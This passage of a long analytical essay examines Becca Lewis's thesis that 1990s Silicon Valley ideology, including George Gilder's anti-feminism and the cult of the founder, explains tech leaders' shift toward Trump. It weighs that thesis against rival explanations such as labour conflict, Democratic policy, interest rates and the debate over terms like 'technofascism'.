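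But Twitter operated under the same law for 16 years before Musk bought it. *Dark Shadows under the Ivory Tower* (Cuenca and Caro, 2024), a study of Musk's ideology, points out that Twitter's co-founder Jack Dorsey had wanted it to be a public service. The law allowed one man to take control but did not make it likely. A public lane might not have prevented it either, since the lane reserved transmission capacity and somebody would still have had to build a public rival to Twitter and attract users. Lewis is more convincing when she says the history helped her to stop taking commercial ownership for granted, because senators seriously considered an alternative in 1994. The outcome would also have embarrassed some of the manifesto's contributors, who had promised an escape from a few powerful media owners.

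Marc Andreessen has a more direct connection to Gilder. In a Forbes ASAP cover story in August 1995, Gilder presented the young Andreessen as the kid who could topple Bill Gates, according to Emergic's *TECH TALK* (2002). In an interview for the Smithsonian the same year, Andreessen cited Gilder's view that the internet would become essentially free within five to ten years. This shows that he knew Gilder's ideas about networks and makes Lewis's statement that the two worked closely together more plausible, but it doesn't show that he adopted any of Gilder's ideas about men or power.

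Nearly three decades later, Andreessen (2023) listed Gilder among the "patron saints" of his outlook in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He also listed Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the founder of Italian futurism, who later helped to write the first Fascist manifesto. Artefacts of Writing's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto revisited* (2025) matches three of Andreessen's sentences to Marinetti's manifesto of 1909. Marinetti wrote that poetry must be "a violent assault on the forces of the unknown", and Andreessen replaced "poetry" with "technology".

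Lewis cites the Italian futurists as an earlier example of people who embraced new technology for reactionary ends. They were obsessed with fast cars, rejected women in public life and looked back to the Roman Empire. She admits that the comparison with her subjects could seem like a big leap, but says Andreessen made the connection himself.

Andreessen did, though the rest of his text complicates it. His list of more than fifty names includes Andy Warhol and the pacifist philosopher Bertrand Russell. He counts "statism, authoritarianism, collectivism" among his enemies, wants liberal democracies to be strong, and says technology does not care about anybody's race or gender. He also says that "we are conquerors", attacks "tech ethics" and "social responsibility" as parts of a campaign against technology, and hopes for a human population of 50 billion. The borrowed passage suits his taste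 for struggle and conquest, but it isn't evidence that he wanted a fascist state in 2023.

Peter Thiel has written more openly against democracy. Lewis did not discuss him on Tech Won't Save Us, but his 2009 essay for the libertarian website Cato Unbound, *The Education of a Libertarian*, is a good test of her argument. In it he wrote, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." Thiel argued that voters will not choose free markets. He blamed this partly on the growth in welfare recipients since 1920 and on women gaining the vote, and called both groups "notoriously tough for libertarians". He therefore gave up on politics and looked for an escape through the internet, outer space and settlements at sea. He wrote that the fate of the world may depend on "the effort of a single person" who builds the machinery of freedom.

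That last idea is a very pure form of the entrepreneur ideal. The passage on women also supports Lewis's view that gender and hierarchy are linked in this thinking, although Thiel was writing about how women vote and Gilder about what they do for families. After readers objected, Thiel added that nobody should lose the vote and that he had little hope that voting would improve anything. In 2009 he wanted to get away from the state and complained that the American government tortured people, but seven years later he spoke for a presidential candidate. His essay shows contempt for democratic politics long before 2024, but someone who read only the essay would not have expected him to seek power in Washington.

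### Whether "technofascism" is the right word

The journalist Michael Malone wrote in the 1990s, "Forget digital utopia. We could be headed for technofascism." AlterNet quotes the passage from Lewis's essay. Lewis reads Malone and the writer Paulina Borsook as describing a Silicon Valley built on "a reverence for unlimited male power", and says the enthusiasts of the time drowned them out.

Malone may have meant something else. His article appeared in Upside, the magazine that had promoted Gilder. Chislenko (1998), in a July summary in *MEDIA*, reported that Malone worried about what would happen to people of middling intelligence, and about a vast upheaval whose consequences nobody had examined carefully. That is a fear of a society that has no use for ordinary people. Such a society could certainly become authoritarian, but the summary does not mention men's power over women.

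Borsook is closer to Lewis. She wrote that the industry's patriarchal outlook was "a little reminiscent of the early celebrants of Eurofascism", but her usual word was "technolibertarian". In *Cyberselfish*, a talk given at Yale in September 2000, Borsook (2001) described a culture that hated government even though government had paid for much of its success. The federal government had been the main customer of the network company Cisco in its early years. An anthropologist studying the Valley, told of this attitude, replied, "We see that all the time!" This supports the continuity thesis, but Borsook called the novelist Ayn Rand the Valley's favourite philosopher and Gilder "sort of" its Thomas Aquinas, and she did not mention fascism in the talk. Later admirers have used stronger language, as in the title of a recent episode of The Nerd Reich podcast, *Paulina Borsook Saw Tech Fascism Coming*.

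Scholars disagree about how to define fascism. One of the best-known definitions comes from the historian Robert Paxton's *The Anatomy of Fascism* (2004). Paxton describes fascists as obsessed with their community's decline and victimhood. They form a mass party of militant nationalists that works uneasily with established elites, abandons democratic liberties and uses violence to cleanse the nation and expand it.

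The 1990s network does not meet this definition. Its members wanted to shrink the state, while Mussolini exalted it. They admired strong individual men but expected those men to run companies, and the network had no mass party or militia. Its members opposed feminism, as fascists generally did, but so did many churches and ordinary conservatives.

The case for the word is stronger for 2025. In Paxton's account, elites need not be fascists themselves, only willing to work with people who are. By then, technology leaders had funded and joined a nationalist president's movement, and Musk was running a project inside the government. Malone's phrase was also a warning about where things were heading, and a warning is of little use if it has to wait until the worst has happened. But this argument depends on whether Trump's movement is fascist. Historians disagree about that, and research on Silicon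 Valley in the 1990s cannot settle it.

The word can also be used so broadly that it covers almost everyone. The late scholar David Golumbia's last book ends with a section on "cyberfascism". A hostile review, *David Golumbia's Cyberlibertarianism*, criticizes him for putting EFF, Wikipedia, Gilder and Thiel under a single label. His list also included Data & Society, the institute that published Lewis's YouTube research. Lewis is more careful and separates EFF's aims from PFF's.

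*The Cyberselfish Revival Shows Libertarianism Continues To Be Misunderstood* (2025), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that "tech fascism" describes what Borsook's admirers dislike better than "libertarianism" does, since technology leaders now support a president hostile to trade and immigration. Reason has an obvious interest in shielding libertarianism from blame, but the article identifies a real gap in the continuity thesis. Someone who wanted government out of the internet in 1995 would have to change a good deal to want a strong president in 2025.

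"Oligarchy", rule by a rich few, avoids some of these problems. It describes Musk's election spending and his ownership of a public forum without requiring proof of what he believes. But it would describe the robber barons equally well, and it leaves out feminism and the cult of the founder, both of which Lewis added to the story. Boucher and McAvan (2026) use "broligarchy" in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, a term that at least indicates that the oligarchs are men.

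Cuenca and Caro prefer the term "illiberalism". In their account, Musk wants a society under "an entrepreneurial tech-elite" and, like governments such as Viktor Orbán's in Hungary, wants to raise birth rates. They trace this partly to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought the freedom of one exceptional person could matter more to society than freedoms everyone uses. Someone who holds that view can move from supporting free markets to supporting rule by the few without changing every belief. They also show that Musk's dislike of the state is selective, since his companies had received an estimated $4.9 billion in government support by 2015.

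Of the three words, "illiberalism" best fits the beliefs Lewis documents, because it covers hostility to equality and to democratic limits without implying a militia or a one-party state. It suits Musk and the Thiel of 2009 better than the Andreessen of 2023, who still praised liberal democracy. Drawing on the sociologist Karl Mannheim, Cuenca and Caro argue that people on top rarely state their ideology until somebody challenges them, which is close to Lewis's explanation of why the Valley's reactionary side stayed hidden. But they describe Musk as a former progressive who became radical, and they think the industry's early founders sincerely believed that technology would make the world more democratic.

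## Old ideology or new interests: responses and rival explanations

People who responded to Lewis's essay mostly agreed with it. AlterNet and Newser summarised it without objection, largely in her own words. Newser made her claim sound broader than it was by saying that hints of "technofascism" had been "popping up" among tech bros for years, whereas Lewis had quoted warnings from two writers of the 1990s. Lewis discussed the essay on This Is Hell! on 11 February 2025 and talked about the cult of male genius on Speaking Out of Place before she moved to MIT.

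Roberto J. González draws on Lewis's research for his account of Gilder in an essay on "techno-tyrants" for the Transnational Institute. He then moves on to more recent figures, such as the blogger Curtis Yarvin, who thinks American democracy has failed, and the investors behind companies that sell surveillance tools to the police. González presents Malone's warning about technofascism as a response to Gilder's popularity, though Malone seems to have worried more about people of middling intelligence.

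González also disagrees with Lewis about Zuckerberg, one of her main examples. He thinks opportunism and fear drive most technology leaders, including Zuckerberg, while Lewis treats Zuckerberg as one of the men following the old blueprint.

No one seems to have published a criticism of the essay that mentions Lewis by name. Other writers explain the same events differently, but they were not answering her, and some of their explanations are compatible with hers.

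### Votes, donations and surveys

The simplest rival to the continuity thesis is that Silicon Valley was once idealistic and lost its ideals. Noah (2026), in *How the Tech World Turned Evil*, describes counterculture idealists who became greedy monopolists. In Fortune, Jonathan Weber (2026) says that an optimism rooted in the counterculture defined the internet industry for most of 30 years and is now fading.

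Voting records don't fit this story or Lewis's very well. Santa Clara County voted Republican in every presidential election from 1972 to 1984, as Ben Tarnoff pointed out in The New York Review of Books. It narrowly voted for the Democrat Michael Dukakis in 1988, and the Valley became Democratic in the 1990s. So the region was conservative before it was liberal, but it moved left in the same years that Gilder was most famous there.

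The Republican period also began too early for Gilder to have caused it. Tarnoff quotes the historian Margaret O'Mara, who says "patriotic midcentury men" with fortunes from Cold War business still ran the Valley then. In 1978 their trade association led a campaign that got Congress to cut the capital gains tax rate by almost half. Gilder published *Wealth and Poverty*, which made a moral case for such cuts, three years later.

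By 2016 the industry's leaders were giving heavily to Democrats. A *Compact* review of six books reports that 80 percent of technology chief executives donated to Hillary Clinton or committees allied with her, and that the industry's employees gave her $60 for every dollar they gave Trump. In a 2017 survey of 600 members of the technology elite, only 8 percent had voted for Trump. Even Musk reportedly preferred Clinton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech shifts right, somewhat, but minus the Old Guard’s views on trade*.

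Donations in 2024 are harder to interpret, because Musk spent so much that the dollar total reflects his choices more than the industry's. Counting people gives a different picture. Tarnoff found about a dozen high-ranking Silicon Valley figures besides Musk who had declared for Trump by September 2024. Before Biden withdrew, eight of his campaign's twenty largest contributors came from the Valley. González writes that seven in ten of the region's tech workers did not vote for Trump. That is close to the figure for all Silicon Valley voters, and ballots are secret, so it may be an estimate for the region's voters as a whole rather than its tech workers.

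A writer in the Dublin Review of Books finds it hard to see how an industry whose workers overwhelmingly vote Democratic could adopt right-wing politics. But Lewis's argument is about the industry's leaders, and employees do not elect them. Musk could buy Twitter and dismiss its moderation teams whatever their members thought, and an investor can fund a candidate without anyone's permission. A small reactionary group can therefore have a great deal of power in a liberal industry.

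The 2017 survey is a harder test of Lewis's argument because it covered leaders. For Lewis to be right, many of them must have voted for Democrats while believing in the entrepreneur ideal, in which founders move society forward. Tarnoff's history makes this plausible. He argues that Clinton and Obama treated technology entrepreneurs as "rock stars, savants", and that this flattery helped win the Valley's loyalty.

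However, the Democratic version of the ideal did not depend on Gilder's male breadwinner. Marc Andreessen has said that a respectable founder of those years was expected to support gay rights and abortion. The figures are consistent with a long-lived belief in founders, but they don't show that anti-feminism was common among the Valley's leaders throughout.

Some people had also moved less far than their 2016 votes suggest. Andreessen and David Sacks both backed the Republican Mitt Romney in 2012, so supporting Trump in 2024 was partly a return to their old party. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, by contrast, did reverse himself. In 2016 he said he would "absolutely" remove a board member for donating to Trump, but in June 2024 he sat beside Trump at Sacks's fundraiser.

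### Employers and workers

The media scholar Nathan Schneider, in *Tech's Turn to Trump was a Labor Story*, argues that technology leaders turned right for the same reason as other business elites: "they want more power over their workers." During Trump's first term, engineers who were hard to replace protested against sexism at work and refused to build tools for the military and immigration enforcement, and some joined unions. Executives responded by restricting the open meetings and chat channels where employees had organised. Musk then made such deep cuts at Twitter that other companies' layoffs looked moderate.

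Haymarket Books' *Against Tech Oligarchy* adds an earlier stage, after the 2016 election, when workers and chief executives protested together against Trump's immigration policies. The workers turned against their employers only when the companies began to cooperate with his administration.

Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *Back Inside the Silicon Valley Class War*, explains why well-paid programmers might have stopped identifying with founders. Someone earning $300,000 or $400,000 a year could once hope to get rich by joining the next big start-up early. As a few giants came to dominate and fewer companies went public, that hope became unrealistic. Marshall adds that employers could risk a conflict with these workers because much of a software company's value lies in existing code, so it can lay off staff without losing revenue for some time.

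Google doesn't fit Schneider's explanation, which implies that the executives with the most rebellious workers should have been the keenest on Trump. Google's employees protested over its dealings with the Chinese government and formed a union, yet Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, was far less committed to Trump than Andreessen or Sacks. Andreessen and Sacks are venture capitalists, who invest in start-ups and employ far fewer people, but they may still have taken the founders' side. O'Mara told KQED's *The Broligarchy Pt 2* that Andreessen, in his 2023 manifesto, partly blamed employees who had pressed companies for more diverse hiring and better conditions.

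The labour explanation overlaps a good deal with Lewis's. Employees challenged the founders' power, some of them over the treatment of women, and the founders reacted. Schneider also sees continuity with the 1990s. In Tech Policy Press he compared the executives at Trump's inauguration with Newt Gingrich's appearance on the cover of Wired in August 1995, and said that critics at the time had already explained such alliances. He and Lewis disagree about how much Gilder matters. Schneider thinks any business elite would have behaved this way. If so, Gilder gave founders a flattering way to describe interests they would have had anyway.

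The essayist John Ganz describes a wider conflict in *Big Tech's Class War Politics*, written for Unpopular Front after the 2024 election. He thinks a minority of technology capitalists want to break the power of educated professionals in their own companies, in government and in the media. They did this at Twitter by removing managers, replacing staff with AI and taking control of what people could publish. Schneider's account leaves open why they would accept limits on immigration when their companies recruit from abroad. Ganz's explanation is that they expect to need fewer workers, or at least more obedient ones.

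Ganz gives gender a smaller part than Lewis does. He thinks the technology capitalists allied themselves with people drawn to racism, religion and nostalgia for male dominance, and that both groups favor hierarchy. Lewis thinks hostility to feminism came first and shaped the admiration for founders. Ganz's version fits Musk and Andreessen better, since both supported Clinton in 2016, but it cannot explain Gilder, who was an anti-feminist before he knew anything about technology.

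Justin Gilmore's *Class Struggle and the New Tech Right*, published by Verso on 12 November 2026, also attributes the change to class struggle. Gilmore rejects greed as an explanation because Biden had assured rich donors that "nothing would fundamentally change". But Biden said that in 2019, as a candidate. Once he was president, his officials' actions gave investors several financial reasons to want him gone.

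### The broken deal with the Democrats

Andreessen gave his own explanation in a January 2025 New York Times interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, *How Democrats Drove Silicon Valley Into Trump's Arms*. Founders once had what he calls "the Deal": they got rich, gave their money away and supported Democrats and fashionable causes, and in return people admired them. He thinks the financial crisis and the Iraq war then radicalised students at the top universities, and that by 2013 the typical new Harvard graduate thought capitalism and technology were evil. He found Biden's officials even more radical than he had feared. After a White House meeting on AI in May 2024, he and his business partner Ben Horowitz agreed in the car park that they were for Trump.

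The dates do not fit this account well. Andreessen backed a Republican in 2012, before the students had supposedly ended the deal, and a Democrat in 2016, after they had. He has also named more than one decisive moment. In July 2024 he said "the final straw" was Biden's plan for a minimum tax on people worth more than $100 million, which would have counted gains on shares they had not sold. People often have several reasons for a decision, but this makes his car park story less convincing.

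Krugman, in *Why Big Tech Turned Against Democrats — and Democracy*, calls Andreessen's claim about universities "completely crazy". He cites a Brookings Institution study that found falling confidence in large technology companies across every age, race, gender, education and party group it examined. This shows that the public did not need Harvard's influence to turn against the industry, but Andreessen could still be right about the young people his companies hired.

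Krugman still agrees that a change among Democrats was a major cause. The Biden administration enforced competition law more strictly and tried to restrain cryptocurrency, in which many of Trump's supporters in the Valley had invested. Tarnoff adds that the administration required developers of large AI models to share safety test results with the government. Stricter competition policy also made it harder for investors to sell start-ups to big companies. Trump promised to undo the rules on AI and cryptocurrency, and investors in military start-ups hoped he would give them more contracts.

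The reaction to the tax plan is hard to explain by interests alone. The plan had no chance of passing Congress, yet Horowitz compared it to Lenin's treatment of the rich. Krugman thinks Biden's officials were treating technology as an ordinary industry, and that this outraged leaders who "still see themselves as special". His explanation therefore depends on something very like the entrepreneur ideal. But the Valley had fought over capital gains tax in 1978, so at least part of the continuity Lewis sees may be in what investors want from government.

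McGillis (2026), in *How liberals lost tech*, disputes that the break began with Biden, except for Andreessen and Horowitz. He thinks others, above all Peter Thiel, sincerely distrust established institutions and regard populism as "the whole point". If he is right, investors like Andreessen and Horowitz should drift away when Trump disappoints them, and the populists should stay. According to McGillis, the writer Jasmine Sun saw a "sense of retreat" among the investors after a year of Trump's second term. This suggests that some people acted on long-held beliefs and others out of convenience.

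In McGillis's own long history of the Valley, the young technologists of the 1970s fitted in naturally with the Democrats. He may be right about the counterculture, but the county around them was voting Republican.

### What an old belief cannot explain about the timing

A belief founders had held since the 1980s cannot by itself explain why several of them changed political sides around 2024. Lewis answers that founders reveal the belief when someone challenges it. But when Jesse Jackson challenged the industry in 1999, and when its own employees did so during Trump's first term, most companies made at least some concessions.

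By 2023 founders had less reason to give way to their workers. According to Tarnoff, American venture capital funds raised a record $173 billion in 2022 and 60 percent less the next year, as interest rates rose and start-ups became harder to sell. Companies that had once competed for engineers were laying them off. Founders faced both a hostile administration and a discontented workforce, and they no longer needed the workers' goodwill as much.

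This explains the investors better than it explains Musk, who bought Twitter before fundraising fell. He had a more personal grievance. In August 2021 the White House left him out of a summit of electric-car makers, reportedly because Tesla opposed unions.

The political scientist Henry Farrell, whom Ganz quotes at length, links old ideas to two crises that happened together. In his view, Democrats lost faith in neoliberalism, the preference for free markets that had guided both parties for decades, while Silicon Valley lost its own shared worldview, known as the "Palo Alto Consensus". In ordinary times, people use such ideas to work out what their interests are and who their allies are. When the ideas fail, people look for new ones, and writers who have been waiting with a diagnosis get their chance.

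On this view, Gilder's books could go almost unread for twenty years and still matter in 2023, when Andreessen listed him among his patron saints. But Gilder was only one of many writers people could draw on, and Farrell thinks business had a lot to do with which ideas they chose. He wrote in American Affairs in 2024 that the industry's political philosophy and business model seem to go together. In *What went wrong with the Silicon Valley right*, his Programmable Mutter note on that article, he describes the Valley's thinking as "drunk on its own business model".

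Farrell's explanation supports the view that old books survive and new readers find them useful, which is a weaker kind of continuity than Lewis's. Some of the movement seems new. Jacobin's *Silicon Valley Is Drifting Farther and Farther Right* (2026) describes a well-funded "rising right-wing intelligentsia", and people who had simply inherited a worldview would have less need to pay for one. Another writer in American Affairs, who identifies with the industry, doubts that Silicon Valley is still the libertarian place critics saw in the 1990s, "if it ever was".

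### Later books

Gil Durán comes closest to Lewis in *The Nerd Reich* (2026). He argues that the industry "revealed its true face" when it backed Trump, so he too thinks this support exposed something older. The book was on the New York Times bestseller list in September, when Hendrix introduced Durán at a sold-out event in New York (*Gil Durán Maps the Rise of the 'Nerd Reich'*, 2026). Durán's main source for the ideology is *The Sovereign Individual* rather than Gilder. He traces Thiel's thinking largely to this 1997 book, in which two investment writers predicted that digital networks would break up large states.

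This supports Lewis's focus on the decade but not on the writer, and it doesn't put feminism at the centre of the story. The Compact review also points out that the prediction failed. Thiel wrote in 2020 that the biggest development since the book appeared was the rise of China, which has a very strong state. The reviewer thinks Durán exaggerates Thiel's power. Thiel had been writing against democracy since 2009 but gave nothing to Trump's 2024 campaign, which is hard to explain if ideology drove that year's donations.

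Jacob Silverman's *Gilded Rage* (2025) is more useful on timing. He starts from the very low interest rates that followed the 2008 recession, which he calls a "historical one-off". Cheap money made many people in technology rich even when their companies produced little, and encouraged them to see themselves as saviours. When rates rose, they needed government help, which Silverman argues Trump would provide "for a fee". A review published by the London School of Economics (LSE, 2026) gives the example of cryptocurrency, which Trump had criticised before he became a passionate supporter, especially once the industry's money reached his campaign.

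The cheap money Silverman cites cannot have created the cult of the founder, since Gilder was already praising entrepreneurs as society's benefactors in 1981. But it could well have spread that cult to many more people and made them angrier when the money ran out.

*Muskism* (2026), by Quinn Slobodian and Ben Tarnoff, is the hardest of the three books to reconcile with Lewis. Slobodian and Tarnoff look for Musk's worldview in his business methods more than in his posts. They find that he wanted government as a customer that would come to depend on him and never wanted to escape from it, whereas the 1990s network wanted government out of the way. Cosmonaut's *Capital's Musk* (2026) notes how carefully they show that decisions by officials and financiers made his rise possible. Lewis's account helps explain why Musk thinks an entrepreneur should be in charge, but selling rockets to the state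 gives him reason to stay close to whoever runs it. Slobodian and Tarnoff even think that his business methods could serve a different politics, as they did when he was selling electric cars to Obama's supporters.
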